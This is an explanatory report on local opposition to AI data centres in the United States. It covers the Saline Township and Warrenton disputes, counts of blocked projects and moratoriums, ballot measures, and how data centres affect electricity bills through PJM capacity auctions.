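# Local opposition to AI data centres, and whether making them pay can answer it

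## What is an AI data centre, and who decides where it goes?

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computer servers and the equipment that stores and moves their data. Companies have run data centres for decades, but the ones they now build to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) are far larger. Across the United States, residents have begun to block, delay and vote down these projects, mostly over electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. Whether those residents are right, and whether companies could answer their objections by paying for the costs the data centres cause, depends partly on how a project gets its land, power and permits, and on what goes into an electricity bill.

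### Size and power

The industry calls its biggest sites "hyperscale". These have at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, according to Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026), in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a guide for the US Congress from its research service, though some cover a million square feet or more. Floor space is a poor guide to the strain on the grid, so planners and utilities rate data centres by electric power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Roughly half of that power runs the computing equipment and about 40% cools it.

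AI pushes the figure up because it runs on accelerators, chips that use a great deal of power to do enormous numbers of calculations in parallel. Training a large model spreads one job over thousands of these chips, which must constantly exchange results, so operators benefit from packing them close together. One current Nvidia rack holds 72. Training also keeps the chips busy. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that training servers work at about 80% of their computing capability, compared with 20% in 2030 for servers that answer users' requests. In 2018 almost none of the country's 16.3 million servers had accelerators. By 2024 about 4.2 million of 30.9 million did, and the laboratory expects nearly 19 million AI servers by 2030.

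US data centres consumed 192 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the US total. Smith and colleagues project that they will consume 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range of 521 to 843. Bove (2026), in *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year*, used International Energy Agency figures to report that data centres accounted for half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025.

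Developers and journalists often express a data centre's power demand as a number of homes, but that number depends on how much of its grid connection the site uses. The average American home used 36.1 million British thermal units of electricity in 2020, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly household site electricity consumption in the United States* (2025). That is about 10,600 kilowatt-hours a year, or a steady 1.2 kilowatts. A 1 GW data centre running at full power all year would therefore use as much electricity as 830,000 homes. But Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres typically use only about 50% of their grid connection, because operators reserve capacity for backup and maintenance. At that rate, the same site would use as much as some 415,000 homes. The lower figure is a better guide to the site's electricity consumption, while the higher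 one is closer to what the grid must be ready to deliver.

### One project, from farmland to construction

Saline Township is a farming community of about 2,300 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. Bridge Michigan reported that in spring 2025, company representatives approached Dennis Wilkin while he was planting soybeans there and offered him what he called an "astronomical" sum for his 287-acre farm. The area's high-voltage power lines had attracted them. The developer, Related Digital, secured an agreement to buy 575 acres and, according to The Sun Times News, proposed three buildings of 540,000 square feet each on the land. The township board learned of the plan in mid-July.

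The site was farmland, so the project needed the board to rezone it. On 10 September the board refused, 4 to 1. Its treasurer said the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the fire service was unprepared for such a site, according to Planet Detroit (2025). Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later, alleging "exclusionary zoning". A Michigan township may not completely ban a lawful land use if there is a demonstrated need for it and land to put it on. Saline Township's zoning code had an industrial category, but no land was in it. The developer's lawyers called the category "mere window dressing" in their complaint, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. The township's own lawyers thought the case would be hard to win and warned that the landowners might add a claim for damages. The board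 voted 4 to 1 to settle, and the consent judgment reached the court on 15 October, five weeks after the refusal.

Under the settlement, the developer pays $14 million for farmland preservation, community projects and fire services. It also accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels, a ban on using water for cooling, and a fund for dismantling the site when it closes.

On 30 October the cloud company Oracle, OpenAI and Related Digital announced the project, and the local utility, DTE Electric, asked the state's regulator, the Michigan Public Service Commission, to approve special contracts to supply it with 1,383 MW. The commission agreed on 18 December, on terms set out in *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025). The contract runs for at least 19 years. The customer pays for at least 80% of its contracted demand even if it uses less, and owes up to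 ten years of those minimum bills if it leaves early. The commission took public comments but declined to hold a contested case, in which outside parties can submit testimony, because it found that the contracts would not raise other customers' costs. That reasoning is open to criticism because consumer advocates wanted a contested case to test whether those costs would rise. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, asked the commission in January 2026 to reopen the matter.

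The project received two environmental permits the same month, Planet Detroit (2026) reported. One covers 14 diesel backup generators and a diesel fire pump, which are expected to emit about 35 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The site would be classed as a major source at 250 tons. The other permit lets the developer destroy nine acres of wetland if it acquires nearly 14 acres elsewhere in the watershed. The state had already granted a waiver in October allowing generator installation to begin.

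The companies broke ground by early June 2026 on a data centre that Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, said would cost $16 billion. In July the township board approved a property-tax break, as a lawsuit settlement required. Oracle had wanted the break calculated on a $43 billion valuation, but the board used the settlement's figure of $4.8 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026).

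Local governments sometimes approve data centres without a lawsuit. In October 2026, the planning commission of Van Buren Township, near Detroit's airport, approved the site plan for Google's 1 GW project, clearing its last major permitting hurdle (House, 2026, *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center*).

### Who decides what

| Body | What it decides | What lies outside its power |
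|---|---|---|
| Town, township or county | Zoning, site plans, local tax breaks | Electricity prices |
| State utility commission | Retail electricity prices, and how costs divide among groups of customers | In Michigan, siting, construction and water use |
| State environmental regulator | Air, wetland and discharge permits, many of them under federal law | Zoning and electricity prices |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Charges for interstate transmission, and wholesale power prices | Retail prices and, with few exceptions, where power plants go |

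None of the bodies in this table weighs a project as a whole. Thousands of people wrote or spoke to the Michigan commission about bills and the state's clean-energy goals, but the commission had no power to move the site. The township board could refuse the site, though its refusal lasted only five weeks, and it had no say over bills. Zoning meetings fill with complaints about electricity partly because the zoning vote is the one residents can influence.

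State legislatures can also change who decides. A recent West Virginia law bars counties and municipalities from limiting data centres "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026).

No single federal permit or process applies to every data centre project, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), but some projects need approval from particular agencies. A new nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an interstate gas pipeline needs a certificate from FERC, and building on federal land needs the consent of the agency that manages it. Filling wetlands generally requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, though Michigan and New Jersey run that programme themselves in certain waters. Air permits come under the federal Clean Air Act, but states usually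 issue them. Virginia had more than 660 data centres in November 2025 and 184 preconstruction air permits for them, the vast majority for backup diesel engines. Some developers build their own gas plants on site, known as behind-the-meter power, and a plant that runs all year can easily exceed the emissions thresholds that backup engines stay under.

The federal government has a larger role in costs than in choosing sites, and the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, signed on 3 December 2026, expands that role. *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 1* (Kershaw, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the cost of a high-voltage line reaches households in two steps. First, FERC approves how much the line's owner may recover and divides that sum among the utilities that use the line. Then the state commission decides which of each utility's customers pay. The commission cannot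 reopen FERC's division or stop a utility from collecting its share. This process applies where a regional organisation runs the grid, as in Michigan. In the Southeast and most of the West, the states handle most of both steps, and FERC's authority does not reach most of Texas.

### The parts of an electricity bill

A household's electricity bill has four main parts. *Energy* is the cost of generating each kilowatt-hour, much of it fuel. *Capacity* is the cost of having enough power plants available for the few hours of highest demand, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and coldest winter nights. Some grid operators buy capacity at auction, including PJM, which covers 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Elsewhere, utilities that own their plants recover the cost through their rates. *Transmission* pays for the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances, and *distribution*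 pays for the local wires that bring it to homes. State regulators may add smaller items, such as help for low-income customers.

Residential customers will pay an average of 18.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2026, according to a federal forecast reported by Facilities Dive. At that price, a home using 10,600 kilowatt-hours a year pays about $1,930, and each cent added to any of the four parts raises its annual bill by $106.

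A new data centre affects these parts differently. The grid has power to spare for most hours of the year, as Lawson and colleagues point out, and planners size it for the peaks. A large customer that never switches off adds to the peak, so it increases the need for capacity and transmission, where the cost is in construction. It has little effect on the neighbourhood wires. It also helps pay for the existing system, and if it pays more than it adds in costs, everyone else's rates can fall. DTE used this reasoning to calculate that the Saline contracts would bring its other customers a net benefit of about $300 million.

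### Cost shifts, externalities, charges and compensation

A *cost shift* happens when part of the cost of serving one customer is added to other customers' bills. *Federal Transmission Pricing* (Meyer, Kershaw and colleagues) gives a simplified example. A 1 GW data centre plans to open in Zone A, and the regional planners approve a new transmission line partly because of it. They split the cost by each zone's share of recent peak demand: 70% to Zone A, 10% to Zone B and 20% to Zone C. If the line costs $100 million, customers in Zones B and C pay $30 million. The data centre's own demand does not count in the first split, because it has not yet opened. The state decides how to divide the remaining $70 million between households and the data centre in Zone A.

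Whether that $30 million is a cost shift depends on what the line does for B and C. Regulators hold that those who cause a cost should pay it and that those who benefit should pay, and these can be different people. Charging the data centre for the whole line would make it pay for reliability that others enjoy. But charging it only for the costs its arrival adds can be too little, since it would then contribute nothing to the older grid it also uses. So the demand that data centres pay their full costs does not specify exactly how much they should pay.

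An *externality* is a cost that an activity imposes on people outside it without compensating them. Generator fumes and cooling-fan noise are clear examples. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed the classic remedy, which is to charge for each unit of harm what it costs other people. Suppose Michigan charged $10,000 per ton of nitrogen oxides (an invented rate). The Saline generators, at 35 tons a year, would owe $350,000 a year. If equipment that halved the emissions cost $100,000 a year, the operator would install it and save a net $75,000 a year. If the equipment cost $300,000 a year, the operator would pay the charge and keep emitting. That would be the right result if the rate matched the harm, because the equipment would cost more than the damage it prevented.

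Pigou's argument applies only partly to higher bills. If demand from data centres drives up the price of capacity, households lose and the owners of power plants gain. Economists generally treat that as a transfer, unlike fumes, which cause a loss with no matching gain. The case for making data centres cover the increase rests mostly on fairness. But when a utility builds a plant or a line for a data centre and spreads the cost over everybody, the data centre uses real resources without paying for them, and Pigou's argument applies directly.

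A *charge* in this sense makes the polluter or heavy user bear a cost, whoever receives the money. *Compensation* goes to the people harmed. A charge paid into the state treasury can lead an operator to clean up its generator, but the neighbours may get nothing for the fumes that remain. A lump sum paid to the neighbours compensates them but gives the operator no reason to run the engines less, because it owes the same amount however often they run. One payment can both discourage the harm and compensate for it if it rises with the harm and goes to the people who suffer it.

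Saline Township has some of each. The minimum bills and the exit payment in the power contract are charges. The noise limit is a rule rather than a charge or compensation. The $14 million is compensation, but it goes to a farmland trust, a community fund and fire services, not to the households nearest the site. Nobody set the amount by measuring harm. The township agreed to it while facing a lawsuit its lawyers expected to lose. Its attorney, Fred Lucas, defended the terms as protections the township would have forfeited in court. Tim Bruneau, a resident, said the sum was "probably a joke for them" and thought the board should have asked for far more.

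## How widespread is the opposition, and what has it stopped?

Opposition to data centres was more than two years old when Saline Township's board refused its project in September 2025. The early disputes concerned single sites. In June 2023 voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled it the next month. The same year, environmental, conservation and homeowners' groups in Virginia formed the Data Center Reform Coalition to fight projects together. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* includes both episodes and identifies 142 opposition groups in 24 states as of March 2025, 42 of them in Virginia.

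Data Center Watch counted 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 at the end of March 2026, spread over 49 states (Rogelberg, 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*). Its first survey counted 142, but covered only the 28 states where Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were planning sites of more than 50 MW, so the rise from 142 to 396 is hard to interpret. Some groups are a few neighbours with a Facebook page, fighting one proposal. Others are chapters of the Sierra Club or established civic groups, with staff who can lobby and lawyers who can sue. The first survey also included groups that oppose only the power plants or transmission lines a data centre might need. The count is therefore a better guide to how many places have organised than to how many people have.

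National organisations have since joined the opposition, with Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the civil rights organisation NAACP backing a coalition of 500 groups. Kevin O'Leary, an investor behind a $100 billion project in Utah, has claimed that Chinese entities fund national organisations that oppose data centres. Rogelberg reported that experts see little evidence for this and regard the opposition as home-grown.

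### Warrenton, Virginia

Opponents can take a long time to win, as they did against Amazon's proposal for a 220,000-square-foot data centre in the town of Warrenton, on a 42-acre plot that cost $39 million. In 2023 more than 500 people came to a town council meeting about it, and nearly 130 spoke against it, including the actor Robert Duvall. The town still granted a special use permit, and in April 2024 its staff approved the site plan with 27 conditions.

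By then a local group, Citizens for Fauquier County, had sued over the permit, over emails the town had withheld, and over the town's handling of an appeal to its zoning board. The town first blocked that appeal and later paid for the zoning board's legal defence. From 2023 on, every council member who had supported the project and ran again lost. The last of them lost in November 2024, leaving a council made up entirely of opponents. Early in 2025 a court order stalled the project for at least a year. By June 2026 the town had removed data centres from the uses its zoning permits, according to Bridges (2026), *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States*, a review of more than 700 federal, state and local policies.

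The Saline Township board settled within five weeks of being sued by the developer. When opponents sued in Warrenton, delay helped them by giving residents time to vote out the officials who had approved the project.

### Counting blocked and delayed projects

Most national figures on what the opposition has stopped come from Data Center Watch, which belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company. Data Center Watch sells its full reports, and priced the one for the second quarter of 2025 at $2,500. It takes no position on whether residents' complaints are justified, but it describes its subject as political risk to projects, and its customers are presumably people who have invested in those projects.

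Data Center Watch's first report counted $64 billion of projects as blocked or delayed. The research ran from May 2024 to March 2025 and covered the previous two years. The Decoder's *Local resistance blocks $98 billion in AI data center projects* gives the figures for the next quarter, and The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) gives the total for 2025. The 2026 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* for the first quarter and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) for the second.

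| Period | Projects | Value | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | 142 (28 states searched) |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | |
| All of 2025 | | $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

These totals combine blocked and delayed projects. Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked when officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition, and as delayed when opposition has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. Of the first $64 billion, only $18 billion was blocked.

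Some projects counted as "blocked" later returned in another form. A data centre complex in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, accounts for $14 billion of that $18 billion. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 after residents objected to its height, noise and use of local resources. Three months later Tract announced a similar project in the Buckeye area, this time with the mayor's support. The tracker counts a new proposal on a nearby site as a separate project, so the $14 billion remained under "blocked". Another developer, DC Blox, withdrew a $500 million proposal near Richmond, Virginia, then proposed a much smaller building on the same land, further from homes. That project also remained under "blocked", although by the tracker's own rule a revived project should count as delayed. A clearer case is Peculiar, Missouri, which ended a $1.5 billion proposal in October 2024 by removing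 data centres from its zoning ordinance.

The delayed column has a different weakness. It includes a project's full value, however short the delay. It counted all $3 billion of a proposal in Powhatan County, Virginia, that the planning commission deferred in July 2024 and the county approved that October. More than half of the $46 billion came from a single development in Prince William County, Virginia, that was held up in court.

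The values come from public sources such as local news and government filings, and they do not all measure the same thing. The $79 million entered for a project in Santa Clara, California, is what the developer paid for the property. Three of the sixteen projects had no disclosed value and added nothing to the total, including Warrenton, one of the opposition's most thorough victories. Saline Township's project could be entered at anything from $4.8 billion to $43 billion, depending on whose valuation was used.

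The number of contested projects is a better measure of the trend than their dollar value. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the value rose by a third while the number of projects nearly quadrupled, from 20 to 75. The average contested project shrank from about $4.9 billion to $1.7 billion. That fits a movement spreading from a few giant sites to many ordinary ones, though it could also mean that the researchers got better at finding small disputes. In the second quarter of 2026, the number of projects fell to 45 and the number of opposition groups barely changed. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead analyst, said that new groups were still forming and petitions still growing, but one petition against a project in Tennessee accounted for more than a third of that quarter's signatures on Change.org.

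TechSpot also reported that the 45 projects made up more than half of the large developments the tracker began following in that quarter. The share among all proposed data centres is probably lower, because the researchers find projects through local news, petitions and social media, which tend to feature contested ones.

### What else holds projects up

Whether opposition caused a delay is often a matter of judgement. In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew its plan for a 250 MW data centre after protests and petitions, but the company blamed a change to the zoning rules that had delayed construction. The protests may have contributed to that change. Data Center Watch itself warned in its first report that attributing delays to opposition alone oversimplifies, since power supply, infrastructure, incentives and the market also matter.

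Power constraints and equipment shortages delay many projects that face no local opposition. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the world's data centre projects due that year could be late because of power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition. Up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), although building usually takes 12 to 18 months.

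SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data centre construction, disputed the gloomier readings of such numbers in June. Its analysts checked building sites by satellite and found that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States, as much as Sightline had found in the whole country. Huxiu's *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026), a Chinese account of the analysis, lists three sorts of delay. Some projects were speculative and had never got going. Some developers had underestimated the work, as at a New Jersey campus that was meant to take four months and took ten. Others had trouble with permits, which delayed an Oracle project in New Mexico from 2026 to 2029.

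The speculative projects matter most for judging the opposition's record. Developers often ask for power in several places and build in one, or ask before they have a customer. Texas's grid operator had received requests for more than 410 GW, and SemiAnalysis judged that about 311 GW of it would never become real capacity. If three-quarters of such requests come to nothing anyway, some of the projects counted as blocked by residents would have failed without them, and no published count corrects for this.

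### Moratoriums

Residents can avoid having to fight a particular project by persuading their local government to act before a developer applies. The usual tool is a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to approving or building data centres. Aton (2026) found in August, in *Coming to a county near you*, that most moratoriums are meant to give officials time to write rules and few are outright bans.

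The most careful running count comes from the Digital Infrastructure Governance & Society (DIGS) lab, affiliated with the University of Virginia. By early November 2026 its staff had reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). Of these, local governments passed 73 in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, more than in the first five months of the year combined. They passed 28 in September. The slowdown may be real, but ordinances from small towns take time to collect, and the lab had not finished compiling October's.

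Other totals run from 76 to more than 500. In August, Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported that the National League of Cities had counted at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a moratorium or a permanent ban, and that the true number was probably higher. In October, Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reported a count by the broadcaster Scripps of nearly 500 towns, cities and counties that had passed a moratorium or banned data centres. *Moratorium Nation*, by the legal scholar Michael Bommarito, describes reading and coding the texts of 348 measures from a separate collection he built.

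Much of the gap between 300 and 500 probably comes from what each count includes. DIGS counts moratoriums that its staff have reviewed and that are still in force. Scripps also counts bans, and its wording covers any place that has ever passed a moratorium, so it would include a six-month pause that ended in the spring, while DIGS would not. The counts also depend on how thoroughly people have searched. In June, Bridges, who leads the DIGS lab's policy database, wrote that at least 20 moratoriums had been proposed since 2025 across all levels of government. Five months later the lab had counted more than 300 in force. Local governments had passed a great many in between, but the lab had also had more time to find them.

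Even the highest count, 500, is only a little over 1% of the roughly 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships in the United States. Some local governments have considered a pause and decided against it. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to impose one, according to *The Rack Report* (2026), a quarterly review by the law firm Perkins Coie.

Most moratoriums are short, and one year is the most common length among the 126 whose terms the DIGS lab has recorded. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause and Santa Fe County, New Mexico, an 18-month one, while Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a halt through 2031 because of its limited water supply. At least 25 moratoriums have been extended, and several cities and counties in California began with 45-day emergency ordinances, then added months or years. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center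 Construction* warns cities that the law limits both the use and the length of a moratorium. Many will expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027, when councils will have to extend them, replace them with permanent rules or start accepting applications.

Many of these places, including Santa Fe County, Harpersville and Independence County, had no data centre proposal to consider when they acted. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2026 after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, where residents had already been fighting a campus. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes such early action as a new phase of the conflict. Because some places act this early, the number of moratoriums is a good measure of how far the worry has spread but not of how much building has been prevented.

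### Polls and ballots

Opposition extends beyond the people who attend zoning meetings. Hunter reported that in a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centres in their local area, and 48% of all adults were strongly opposed. In June, the energy research service Heatmap Pro similarly found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their homes. Asking about local construction affects the results, since an earlier survey cited in Data Center Watch's first report found that most Americans supported building data centres in general but were sceptical of one in their own community.

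The opponents Gallup surveyed most often objected to data centres' use of resources such as water and energy. Quality of life came next, followed by higher utility bills and then pollution, especially noise. The order was slightly different in the moratoriums the DIGS lab studied, where officials mostly cited residents' concerns about utility rates, water use and higher costs. Officials who have to justify an ordinance may prefer reasons they can put a number on. Charges could meet some of these objections more easily than others, because a utility can calculate a bill, but it is much harder to say what would make up for a changed neighbourhood.

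Votes are stronger evidence of opposition than polls, because people can tell a pollster they oppose something and do nothing about it. Port Washington, Wisconsin, a lakeside city of about 12,000 people, appears to have been the first US municipality to hold a referendum on data centres, in April 2026 (Katzenberger, 2026, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*). A large data centre campus was already on the way there, and voters chose to add hurdles for future projects (Krawczyk, 2026, *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*). By 11 August, US voters had decided four local measures, and the side favouring tighter limits had won every time (Ballotpedia, 2026).

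On 3 November voters in ten states decided 47 more measures. Of the 34 that would restrict data centres, 33 passed. The other 13 would have permitted or supported them, often by advising local officials to do so. All 13 failed, with an average yes vote of 20.2%, counting each community equally regardless of size. The restrictive measures varied in strength. Two communities in Kansas prohibited large data centres along with certain battery storage, while Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires a public vote on any project above $450 million at a former car plant. A milder measure in Perry, Ohio, asked for a financial guarantee from any data centre that receives a tax break.

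These places are not a random sample of the country, because questions mostly reach the ballot where people are already arguing about them. But voters opposed data centres whether that meant voting yes to a restriction or no to an approval, so a habit of voting yes cannot explain the results. Races between candidates are less clear. Warrenton's voters removed every council member who had backed Amazon's project, but in September Data Center Watch found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections.

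In October 2025 developers pulled a data centre project from the agenda in Matthews, a suburb of Charlotte, North Carolina, after Mayor John Higdon told them it faced unanimous defeat. The project would have funded half of Matthews's budget. Higdon told Fortune (2026) that messages from residents ran "999 to one against" and that he was sure anyone who voted for it would lose office.

### The effect on construction

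SemiAnalysis has made the most direct test of whether moratoriums slow the building of data centres. Its analysts checked whether each project in its forecast that lies in an area with restrictions still needed an approval that the local government had stopped giving. In September 2026 they found about 20 GW in such areas, of which only 1.5 GW faced delay, according to Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*. In the October update, three projects totalling 2.3 GW faced delay, out of 21 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to come online in the United States in 2027.

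A pause on rezoning does not affect a developer that already has its rezoning, and a one-year pause does little to a project that will not need a permit for two years. Most local bans are also in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new facilities are going elsewhere (Tilton 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*).

The SemiAnalysis finding contradicts Data Center Watch less than it seems to. SemiAnalysis tested moratoriums, but most of the blocked projects in Data Center Watch's first report were refused or withdrawn without one. A forecast of what will be built also leaves out projects that developers withdrew, as in Matthews, or never proposed because the county looked hostile. SemiAnalysis sells its forecast of a boom, much as Data Center Watch sells reports on the threats to it. Still, most of the 2027 construction can be seen from the air. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros,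 Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counted more than 24 GW at an advanced stage on just 40 campuses. Opponents have stopped particular projects, but the industry is still growing at record speed.

Local opposition has made it harder to find sites. In its review of the first half of 2026, the property firm CBRE named local approvals, along with power and fibre-optic connections, as a constraint on new data centres, even though construction was at a record (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*). The larger threat to construction now comes from states, which can hold up permits over a much wider area than a town can. Texas froze its environmental regulator's permits for data centres on 21 September, including those for on-site power plants, and Oregon stopped issuing data centres air and water-discharge permits until July 2027. Texas alone accounts for nearly 30% of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects the country to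 add in 2028, and most of that year's projects have not broken ground. Barkin and colleagues thought some Texas projects could absorb a pause of a few months. They estimated that a pause running through the legislative session, which ends in May 2027, would last about eight months, too long for some campuses racing to open that year.

*US data center capacity set to nearly double by 2028* (Morales, 2026) reports a forecast, published in December, that US capacity will nearly double by 2028 despite the bans, and nearly triple if developers also finish the sites at risk of delay. Opposition is only one possible cause of those delays, but the 2026 bans will mostly affect projects that would have opened years later.

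## Do data centres raise other people's electricity bills?

Utility rates are among the main reasons officials give for pausing data centres, and the evidence supports their concern in PJM, a grid and power market that covers 13 states. Data centres there added about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour to the wholesale cost of power in the first half of 2026. Nationally, however, electricity prices from 2019 to 2024 tended to fall, after inflation, in the states where demand grew fastest. A new data centre can raise or lower other people's bills, depending on what it costs to serve, how much it pays and how long it stays.

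### The arithmetic of one new customer

A hypothetical utility has $1 billion a year of fixed costs, mostly for lines and power plants it has already built, and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. It must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs, plus fuel. If a data centre starts using another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a steady 228 MW, the utility can spread its fixed costs over more sales, but it also has to build more to serve the data centre. The table shows how the charge varies with that extra cost, and how this affects the bill of a home using 10,600 kilowatt-hours a year, the US average.

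| Case | Fixed costs | Sales (kWh) | Charge per kWh | Change in a home's annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1.0 billion | 10 billion | 10.0 cents | |
| It adds $100 million a year | $1.1 billion | 12 billion | 9.2 cents | $88 less |
| It adds $200 million a year | $1.2 billion | 12 billion | 10.0 cents | none |
| It adds $400 million a year | $1.4 billion | 12 billion | 11.7 cents | $177 more |
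| It adds $400 million, then leaves | $1.4 billion | 10 billion | 14.0 cents | $424 more |

The break-even is $200 million because the data centre pays that much at the old rate, for 2 billion kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each. Growth lowers the charge when a new kilowatt-hour costs less to supply than the average existing one, and raises it when it costs more.

The table assumes that everyone pays the same rate, but regulators can set different rates for different customers. If the state commission makes the data centre pay the whole $400 million, other customers still pay 10 cents. But a discount can raise other customers' rates even when the data centre is cheap to serve. Suppose it adds only $100 million of costs, but the utility offered it a rate of 3 cents to win its business. It then pays $60 million, and covering the remaining $40 million raises other customers' rate to 10.4 cents.

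Outsiders often cannot check whether data centres are raising other people's bills. Many data centres sign special contracts with utilities, often with deep discounts, and confidentiality agreements keep consumer advocates from seeing the terms, according to a report discussed in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026). Google's charity, Google.org, helped to fund this Columbia University review.

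### Capacity prices in PJM

A data centre can raise other people's bills through a capacity auction even if nobody builds anything to serve it. For each year from June to May, PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and buys enough capacity to cover both. It pays every plant it accepts in an area the same price, however old the plant is. A small rise in demand can raise that price a lot, because owners cannot build new plants quickly and households do not cut their peak demand when capacity becomes more expensive.

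Suppose, in round numbers, that PJM buys 100,000 MW at $100 per megawatt-day, which costs $3.65 billion a year. Data centres then add 5,000 MW of demand and the price doubles. The total cost rises to $7.67 billion, of which the data centres pay $365 million. Everyone else pays $7.3 billion, twice as much as before, for the same capacity.

The actual capacity price rose much further. According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), from New Jersey's utility regulator, it went from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, and no auction since has cleared below $325.

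Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, has estimated how much of the cost comes from data centres by comparing each auction's result with what it would have been had PJM's demand forecast contained no data centres. Its most widely quoted finding, repeated by RTO Insider, is that data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the 2025/26 auction, or 63%. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) is consistent with this. It attributes $23.10 billion to data centres over the first three auctions, including $7.27 billion in the second and $6.50 billion in the third, which leaves $9.33 billion for the first. PJM's *2025/26 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024) confirms the $14.7 billion. In July, Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) added the fourth auction.

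| Year from June | Price per MW-day | Auction cost | Due to data centres | Share | Data centre demand in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% | 21,470 MW |
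| All four | | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% | |

The share attributed to data centres has fallen while their demand has nearly tripled, and much of the fall is due to a price cap. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, negotiated the cap for the second and third auctions. The monitor calculated that the third would have cost $26.3 billion without it. The price would have been $523 per megawatt-day, according to PJM figures in Charles River Associates' *Grid Under Pressure* (2026). The cap limits how much data centres can add to the price, so the falling share does not mean that they are putting less pressure on the market.

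The 63% is a share of one auction's cost, and capacity is only one part of a household's bill. A better figure for bills is the monitor's estimate that wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026 and would have cost $103.40 without data centres' effect on capacity prices. The $11.11 difference would add about $118 a year to the average home's bill if its utility passed on the full cost. Utility Dive (2026) reported a slightly lower difference through July, $10.48, and noted that the estimate excludes any effect data centres have on energy prices and transmission.

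Many households will pay less than that. PJM cautioned that multiplying the price by the quantity overstates what customers pay, because some utilities supply themselves or have contracts that do not follow the auction price (Power Magazine). Maryland's consumer advocate expected many households to pay slightly more after the 2026/27 auction, while Baltimore Gas and Electric customers could pay slightly less after certain credits (Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices*).

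Data centres also pay part of the increase themselves. If they paid for capacity in proportion to their share of forecast peak demand, they would cover about $0.7 billion of the $9.3 billion in the first auction, when their share was about 5%. In the fourth auction their share was nearer 13%, and they would cover about $2 billion of the $6.3 billion. That leaves a little over $4 billion for everyone else, about half as much as in the first auction. Others could pay more, because some of the data centres in the forecast may never open and would then pay nothing.

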